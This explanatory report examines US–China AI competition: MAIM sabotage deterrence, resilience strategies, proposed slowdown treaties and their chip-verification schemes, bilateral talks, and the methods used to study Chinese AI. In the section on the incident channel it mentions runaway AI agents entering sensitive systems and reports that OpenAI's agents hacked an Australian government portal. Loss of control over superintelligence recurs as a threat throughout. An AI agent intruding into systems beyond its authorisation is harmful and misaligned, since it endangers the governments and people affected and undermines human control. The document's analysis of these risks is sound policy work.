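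### What would a Chinese lead mean?

None of this shows that the United States could safely fall behind. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules for AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, quotes his description of China as "currently autocratic" and his fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI to watch everything people do.

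In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. It is also unclear why a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and all other sources of national power.

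Doubts that a seven-month lead would let the United States dominate China apply equally to a Chinese lead. Anyone who thinks AI is powerful enough to make a Chinese lead intolerable should expect China to feel the same about an American one. Even if China couldn't dominate the United States, its lead could still do harm, for example by helping other governments monitor their citizens.

A related worry is that if only one country holds back, the other will keep going. RAND's game-theory report suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no government is certain that its rival would race regardless, because holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain.

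This is plausible for the Chinese government but less so for Chinese companies, which would want customers whatever American ones did.

Few people want a drastic pause by one country alone. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% or 2%. Even Pause AI, a group that wants to halt AI progress, is mainly asking for a treaty that China would also sign.

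### Threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI published "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could always retaliate.

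A state would act when a rival's project seemed likely to produce superintelligence, because success could let the rival dominate everyone else and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. It would begin with secret sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Every government would know that its own project faced the same threats, so all of them should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already approaching this situation, because sabotage is much easier than the other ways of protecting themselves.

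*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* lists two other parts of its strategy. One is to keep advanced chips and other dangerous capabilities from spreading. The other is to stay competitive so that nobody else reaches superintelligence first, which fits awkwardly with a plan to stop everyone from reaching it.

MAIM works only if states can see how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could probably delay superintelligence but not prevent it for good. They also worry that a government might fire missiles at a site because it wrongly believed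 a rival was training a dangerous system there.

It's also uncertain whether sabotage would do enough damage. Few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. Developers may soon use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, although attackers will have AI too. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. If secret and digital attacks stopped working, only open physical attacks would be left, and a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a training run is hard to believe.

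The attacks might not stay limited either. Katzke and Futerman point out that a government may be more willing to attack if it thinks cyberattacks or conventional weapons won't provoke full retaliation. This is a serious problem for MAIM because mild threats, though believable, may not deter anyone, and severe ones could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, so it encourages miscalculation. That claim seems too strong, because a government certain that its project would fail would have no reason to start it. In practice, though, no government could be certain of this.

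Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that seeking total dominance through ASI is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence. It also says Americans should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. The self-defence argument is reasonable, but Chinese analysts could fully recognise AI's strategic importance without believing that ASI is near.

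Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with the plan to build a lead. A country protects its lead by securing its models and data centres, but MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### Preparing for accidents and attacks

Two RAND papers focus on resilience. In the first, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering rivals' military AI. Their aim is to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They say explicitly that this isn't a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

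Their inspiration is the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman recount that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, because such weapons reduced the incentive to strike first. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could recover quickly from an attack would be a less tempting target, and would be under less pressure to act on an uncertain warning.

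*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a way to compete. The pentathlon's five contests are developing AGI, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the world's AI ecosystem, using AI for military power, and managing AI's risks. Jackson expects accidents to become routine as companies connect autonomous agents to complicated systems where failures can interact unexpectedly. Many companies don't seem ready. In a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

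Jackson argues that what matters is the total benefit over many years, minus the losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts a year later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 20. It catches up four years after the first country started, then pulls ahead by 20 a year.

This argument applies to futures between great abundance and catastrophe. Resilience offers little protection if ASI escapes control entirely, or if the first country to build it can disarm the others at once. Resilience could also make racing more attractive, because in most formal models a country is more willing to race when it expects a disaster to do less harm.

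Political leaders may not have the patience for resilience either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after AGI had arrived. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

A country can also make its rivals safer without their agreement. Rendall and colleagues suggest giving away solutions to the alignment problem, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of ASI. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison has limits because some alignment methods also make a model more useful, and sharing those could help a competitor catch up.

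### What each proposal assumes about China

| Proposal | What has to be true of China | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Build a lead and spend it | It would keep advancing if the United States slowed down, but couldn't steal or quickly close the lead, and wouldn't attack to stop it | The lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, but American companies' security is too weak to rule out theft |
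| Threaten sabotage | Its leaders fear American ASI enough to attack, can tell when it is close, and believe the United States would attack them too | National plans barely mention AGI, and outsiders can't easily see progress inside laboratories |
| Build resilience | It wouldn't gain a decisive advantage by being first, and other countries could keep up with its military AI | Nobody knows, because no country has built ASI |

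The effect of threatening sabotage depends most on whether Chinese leaders expect ASI soon. If they don't, they have little reason to threaten American projects, and MAIM would restrain only China. The American threat would also be harder to carry out because Chinese companies rent perhaps a fifth of their compute abroad. The United States might have to attack a data centre in a third country, although it could restrict the supply of chips there instead.

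The benefit of resilience depends least on China's intentions, because being able to recover from an attack or an accident helps a country whether or not its rival is racing.

The case for staying ahead depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones. If Chinese developers would advance just as quickly alone, the United States can slow down only for as many months as it is ahead. If they rely on American models as much as ChinaTalk estimates, an American slowdown would slow them too, so the United States would lose less of its lead, but it would also have less reason to fear that China will overtake it.

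## Could the two countries agree to slow down, and what have they agreed so far?

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position to the other, but they are a long way from agreeing to this. They have held talks and promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials also say the two presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. Researchers outside government have designed agreements that would, but most of these need inspection methods that are still in development, and neither government has shown much interest in them.

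### Three proposed agreements

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published "Plan A", a story about the coming years. *AI 2040* describes the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote a little of the plan, calls joint regulation with China the plan's linchpin. In the plan's scenario, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces American officials that they are losing control. Their analysts keep warning that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone, so the United States seeks a deal with China.

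The two governments then track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them in audited data centres called "whitesites", according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). AI still improves quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at systems as capable as human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. The developers later deploy millions of these systems. Plan A is therefore a slowdown only compared with an intelligence explosion, since the economy in the story still roughly doubles every year.

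The untracked 1.5% of chips could be a problem during a pause. For China, 1.5% of the computing power estimated by the Institute for Progress is equivalent to about 69,000 H100s. A secret project with 1.5% of a country's compute would have about one sixty-sixth as much as the tracked projects, so it would normally fall far behind. But while the tracked projects were paused, even a slow project could eventually overtake them.

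The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much shorter pause in "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion" (January 2026, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*). Frontier development would stop for about a month while delegates drafted treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would bring. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights or do anything similarly aggressive. A country that broke these conditions would lose its say in the treaties.

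Under MacAskill's convention, governments would give up very little before they know what they will get. But he expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because it would be unlikely to accept anything else. China would then stop its developers in return for a chance to comment. It might accept this if it expected to lose the race anyway, but probably not if it was only a few months behind.

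The strictest of the three designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that ASI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous progress while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require owners to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. It would also prohibit research that brings ASI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

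These two limits fit together. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need only a month, so inspectors have to find fairly small groups of chips as well as the giant data centres that are easy to spot by satellite.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
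|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Runaway self-improvement, and for a time any progress beyond genius-level AI | Both governments, by tracking chips and auditing data centres | Early detection should keep a cheat from getting far |
| MacAskill's convention | Frontier development, for about a month | Each country has to show that it has paused | The country loses its place at the convention |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and research towards ASI | The coalition's own inspectors | Sanctions at first, and sabotage or force in the last resort |

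MIRI's enforcement terms resemble the threats of sabotage in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), except that governments would agree in advance on what counts as a violation and would have inspectors to look for it. This would make a mistaken attack less likely, but attacking a nuclear-armed country wouldn't be much easier. The treaty would therefore probably work better against small countries and companies than against its two main members.

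Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026, July version) think their proposed treaty could technically prevent artificial superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

### How could each side check on the other?

In most formal models, rivals can restrain each other only if each would detect the other speeding up. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods of detection. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and tips from whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require visits to data centres and chip factories, or special features in the chips.

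A chip register is the natural place to start, because only a few factories in the world make advanced AI chips. Each chip would get an entry when it left the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors could then visit a data centre, count the chips and compare the total with the register.

This would work much better for new chips than for old ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled computing power in China has a very wide range, and even the low end would be enough for several hundred clusters of 1,000. The range would shrink if both governments disclosed their records, but the companies that smuggled the chips would have good reason to keep them hidden.

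The location of chips doesn't reveal how they are used. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers or train its successor, so an agreement that allows one and bans the other needs checks on workloads. A developer could keep a sealed log of each job, and an inspector could ask it to rerun a randomly chosen part on a trusted machine. If the results didn't match, the log would be false. Sensors attached to the chips could also measure how heavily they were used, which would reveal any jobs missing from the log.

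*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts more than 20 verification mechanisms into six layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a country that defeated one could still be caught by the others. Testing the AI products that companies sell wouldn't be enough, according to the report, because it would miss secret uses, including unsafe research, and wouldn't show how a developer had trained a model.

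Ben Harack and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, but others would need large investments in new monitoring equipment. Plan A allows one to two years for developing verification that doesn't depend on trust, so a government that waited for an emergency to start would be too late for MacAskill's one-month pause unless it accepted cruder checks.

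Inspections also create risks. An inspector might learn trade secrets or help to steal a model, and a full list of data centres is useful to anyone planning to sabotage them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* left important questions for later research, including how a determined government would try to cheat and what response to a violation would be proportionate.

### Better algorithms weaken limits on compute

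A limit on compute is a stand-in for a limit on dangerous abilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a developer's argued demonstration that a system is safe. It uses limits on pre-training compute instead, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss such approvals in detail. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.)

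But developers keep finding ways to achieve the same result with less compute. If new methods cut the amount needed to a third every year, then after five years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would produce a model that takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> today. The larger figure is above the training threshold in China's proposed export controls, but the treaty would still permit the smaller run.

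Changes in how developers train models cause a similar problem. Reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of American companies' compute, comes after pre-training, so a limit on pre-training alone would not cover it.

Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess how fast methods were improving, and eventually the limit would interfere with ordinary uses of computers. MIRI proposes restricting research into better methods. This addresses the problem directly, but compliance is much harder to check because a new algorithm can start as a few lines on a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and informers. Many scientists would also object to a ban on publishing mathematics.

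Plan A treats limits on compute as temporary. It assumes that people won't be able to build dangerous AI on chips that nobody can track for about ten years, and calls for researchers to use that time to solve alignment. If algorithms improve faster than the plan assumes, it fails even if both countries obey it.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The two governments' own talks have been about much smaller steps. Their first official meeting on AI was in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, considers it a failure. It reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is more positive and credits the talks with a later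 agreement.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This was the first limit on AI that the two leaders had endorsed together. It was an easy promise to make because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement included no way to check that either side was keeping the promise.

The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, and thinks a grand bargain on AI is neither realistic nor desirable. Yet Chinese negotiators wanted better chips in 2024. They may want them less now, since Beijing is holding back H200s that the United States has approved for sale. The United States could therefore get less from China in return for easing chip controls than it would have two years ago.

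Official talks on AI then stopped for two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume them, as China's foreign ministry confirmed to the South China Morning Post (2026) and other media the following week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the trip. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

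The first meeting took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. This arrangement ensures senior people attend, but it makes economic officials responsible for AI safety and leaves the talks vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and chips. The United States has no obvious alternative. Asia Society counts at least nine American bodies that could contribute, but none clearly controls model testing, release decisions or diplomacy on AI risk.

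Xi then visited Washington, where he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the one from China's State Council refers to "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

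The incident channel could be useful even if the countries keep competing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if runaway AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems. The other government would have no way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. The scenario is plausible because OpenAI's agents had already hacked an Australian government portal.

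But neither official statement defined an "incident". An investor quoted in the same article asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

Chinese negotiators apparently saw this gap too. They told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and the specifics would have to wait until November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what the two sides might settle then. They could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could also decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. A penalty for not reporting would oblige both countries to use the channel.

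### Did the November dialogue take place?

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date.

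It's unclear whether the meeting happened. On 24 November, Abiri described it in the Chinese magazine Caixin as still to come, and argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the talks had taken place. The two governments may have postponed the talks or held them without publicity.

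On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures but then extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Both governments evidently wanted to preserve the trade truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

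### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

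If both governments mean this, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But so far the evidence is mostly Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry used similar language and mentioned no limits on military systems.

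The Czech article also discusses what would count as human involvement. A commander might approve an entire operation in advance and let AI pick the targets, or might have to confirm every strike. Bessent's words are compatible with either rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations are "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance.

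Monitoring would be harder here than for training runs. An inspector can count chips, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program gives the order to fire, and its software could be changed in minutes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. That could happen even in an army that intended to keep its promise.

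Other military talks suggest that written rules on AI may come slowly. Officials from the two countries met in Washington in early November about crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month about unsafe encounters at sea. They still hadn't finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing revealed after the September summit, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Rules for AI could take even longer because there are almost no precedents for them, while talks on ships and aircraft can draw on decades of precedents.

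Bessent was clear that the understanding wouldn't slow the competition. "We must stay ahead," he said in the same interview, and he described American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because he is confident in the American lead. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

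### A world organisation, or no global rules

China wants international AI rules as well as talks with Washington. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi repeated the proposal at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. AI Safety in China reported that the organization would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A foreign ministry spokesman has since called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, but said the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*).

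As described, the organisation would have little to do with slowing AI down. Its purposes include spreading AI, and China has been building support for its approach mainly in poorer countries. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organisation could still write shared safety standards, and a treaty might one day need a body like it to employ inspectors. But the United States would be unlikely to open its data centres to an organisation that China had designed.

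Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. But after the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together.

These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Trump seems to object more to international bodies and expensive rules than to a deal between two presidents. But he also ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and halting large training runs would almost certainly destroy that much value at the companies involved. All three designs therefore require something that current American policy excludes, though MacAskill's requires it only briefly.

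### What companies have done themselves

Companies could slow down without waiting for governments. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that Elon Musk also supported Amodei's September call for developers to pace themselves together. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work.

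Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, so it will have better methods to use in January, and its competitors haven't stopped either.

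The delay may matter less for the days it gains than for showing that a leading developer can hold back for over a month without obvious disaster. If the other leading companies did the same, the effect should be much larger, because no competitor would offset the delay. Amodei asked for this in September, but it hasn't happened.

Developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal oversight in late September. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should help keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The audits and controls could also produce some of the records an international inspector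 would want. But no Chinese company took part, and the accord doesn't include a slowdown or stop anyone from training a larger model.

### How people in China see American calls for restraint

Chinese state media and commentators tend to suspect that American talk of safety is meant to keep China behind. Asia Times reported that, before the September summit, they said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage, and predicted that Washington would keep tightening its controls. Washington tightened them again within two months.

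A call for everyone to slow down invites the same suspicion. If both countries slow equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls and prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that his plan would preserve an American lead. That doesn't make his safety concerns insincere, but it will be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a proposal designed to reassure Washington.

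Not all state media take this line. Yuyuan Tantian wrote in the autumn that the prospects for cooperation had improved, that both sides were willing, and that the remaining question was how. It also reported a California state senator's suggestion that his state could try cooperation before the federal government did.

Chinese safety researchers are more concerned with whether anyone will be able to control advanced AI than with which country leads. *AI Safety in China* collected experts' views after the May summit, and many were cautiously optimistic about talks. An expert at a leading national security think tank had earlier warned both that humans could lose control of AI and that the technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other. A later issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that in late 2025 a senior legal scholar wanted China's planned AI law to let the central government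 pause the development or use of systems that pose existential risks.

The scholar's proposal is closer to MIRI's treaty than to anything either government has put forward, though it would apply only when a system was judged dangerous. It would also give the Chinese government the power to order its own companies to stop, which a government needs before it can agree to a pause. China's government could probably do this already, given that it forced Meta and Manus to separate. The US government relies on a voluntary accord and would probably need a new law before it could promise a pause.

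The two sides could start by sharing what each does better. The Carnegie Endowment thinks American developers may lead in tests and safeguards, while Chinese regulators have four years of experience in registering and testing models. Sharing this knowledge wouldn't require either side to slow down or accept inspectors. It would also give officials in each country some practice in judging the other's tests, which they would need before relying on those tests in a treaty.

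## How reliable are the methods behind the descriptions and the proposals?

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese AI comes from translated documents, interviews, economic models and counts of papers. These methods go wrong in different ways, so a conclusion is much more reliable when several of them support it. The proposals rest on weaker methods, because nobody has yet observed how a race to superintelligence (ASI) ends.

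### One Chinese term, two conclusions

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* quotes the plan's line about AGI in the original Chinese, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The line doesn't make clear whether 通用人工智能 means "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". China is looking for routes to human-level AI if the first reading is right, but may only want more versatile versions of today's tools if the second is.

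The history of the Chinese term supports translating it as "AGI". In Kuo's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the research centre CSET say that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept as the English one. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This is good evidence of what writers who add the acronym mean, but weaker evidence of what officials mean when they use the Chinese term alone.

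CSET's publications don't all use the same translation. Hannas and colleagues used "AGI" in their study of Wuhan, while CSET's translation of Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, uses "general purpose AI". Zhu heads a Beijing institute that aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, so "general purpose AI" understates the institute's ambition.

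Sceptics often cite a 2023 People's Daily article that contrasts "general AI" with specialised AI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes more of the passage, which also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can draw inferences as humans do. The article therefore supports the sceptics less than they suggest. Chan's better evidence is Beijing's actions on chips, compute and open models, which don't depend on a translation. However, the export licences proposed in October weaken the point about open models.

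Context can settle whether the Chinese term means AGI, as a military article shows. Rong and Hu, of China's National Defense University, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) in PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper. They spell out the Chinese term once, use the English letters "AGI" from then on, and reject the view that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. They also want China to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. The article shows that some influential people in the Chinese military take AGI seriously, but its translator found no visible follow-up. The translator also thinks that much of Johnson's evidence for a national AGI strategy fits "general-purpose AI" better.

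The typical error in reading documents is to use one translation of a term everywhere, and counting words can spread that error over hundreds of texts. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) collects Chinese policy documents with five search terms, one of which it translates "roughly" as AGI. The rough translation doesn't affect which documents the search finds, because the longer Chinese term contains another of the search terms, "AI". But counting the matches would be a misleading way to measure interest in AGI. Even simple counts can differ. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds 30 mentions of AI in the new plan, while another count found more than fifty.

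Readers can agree on what a plan says and still disagree about how important it is. Trivium China saw the new plan's mention of AGI as a milestone, but Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the same plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* reports that the four people who translated the 2017 plan reached three different views of its significance, including that it was "not a moonshot" and that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre.

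### What interviews miss

Interviews can reveal what documents leave out, but interviewees have their own reasons for talking. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes nine days of visits in 2026 to companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. Its author warns that the hosts were trying to make a good impression, that the visitors met only a few people at each company, and that there was little room for political questions. Its report that regulators were leaving developers alone came from one late-night conversation.

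The newsletter's conclusion that AGI isn't these companies' concern goes further than its evidence. Researchers did say they were busy with the safety problems of current models. But one at Moonshot defined AGI as the point when AI could do his job as well as he could, and Asia Society's contributors heard a similar definition in Shanghai, "smart enough to do human work". Many American developers are aiming for AI that could do an AI researcher's job. The Chinese researchers describe it more modestly, but a modest answer is also safer to give foreign visitors who are taking notes.

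People may also not know what their government is planning. In July 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that they faced no pressure to stop releasing open models. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering restrictions on exporting advanced models, and in October the Commerce Ministry proposed some. The laboratory heads may not have been told, or they may have been largely right, since the proposal promises automatic licences for open releases. Nobody could tell which from the interviews alone.

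### Counting papers

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses publication records to measure how often researchers in different countries wrote together or cited each other, so its method doesn't depend on what people choose to say. It covers nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, plus 1.2 million other papers that cite them.

Raw counts favour large countries, so the study compares each count with an expected number. In 2021, for example, France wrote 52 papers with Tunisia and 198 with Italy, but those were 15% of Tunisia's international papers and only 5% of Italy's. For every year the researchers generated 500 random networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total of joint papers. They then calculated

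z = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation of the random networks

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties (scores above 2) with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. The two countries have produced more joint papers than any other pair since 2008, and the number has kept rising, but more slowly than expected. Gallo and colleagues infer from this that they are "holding back".

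That inference about motive is the weak point. The gap has been growing since 2000, long before Washington treated AI as a race, so the current rivalry can't be the original cause. The data also end before ChatGPT and the broad chip controls. By the same measure, most of the largest producers of AI research are growing further apart, including allies. Britain, Germany, Italy and France have no significant ties with each other either. The method uses a high baseline for collaboration between two very productive countries, although researchers in large countries also have more potential partners at home. Rivalry may explain part of the American–Chinese gap, but the study can't show how much.

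The results for other countries are more informative because they compare each country's ties with both powers. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. India, Singapore and South Korea did the reverse, while France, Japan and Canada moved closer to both.

### Simulating two economies

With a simulation, the danger is that the assumptions already contain the conclusion. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, compare the American and Chinese economies over about twenty years. In their main model, people and AI agents produce separately, and total output is

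Y = φ<sub>H</sub>N<sup>α</sup>R<sub>H</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + φ<sub>A</sub>A<sup>α</sup>[R<sub>A</sub>(1 + δs)]<sup>1−α</sup>

N is the number of workers, and A is the number of AI agents. R<sub>H</sub> and R<sub>A</sub> are the capital that each group uses, and each φ is the efficiency of the corresponding group. The exponent α is about 0.59 in both countries, and δs adds up to 20% as AI matures. Qian and Liu find that China could narrow the output gap with the United States and, under some conditions, overtake it.

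This result largely follows from their inputs. They hold the efficiency of American AI at 688 for the whole period. Chinese AI efficiency is 688 divided by one plus the American lead on benchmarks, which they put at 21.7% at the end of 2023 and 3.4% a year later. Chinese efficiency therefore rises from 565 to 665 in one year and then approaches the fixed American level. The assumed acceleration in the number of Chinese AI agents comes partly from installations of industrial robots, which are very different from software.

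The starting values are even harder to believe. To estimate how efficient AI is, Qian and Liu work out what each country would have produced in 2019 at its 2010 efficiency. They credit AI with the rest, including gains from better management, education and everything else that raised productivity in those years. By their formulas, AI agents produced about 40% of China's output and about 30% of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

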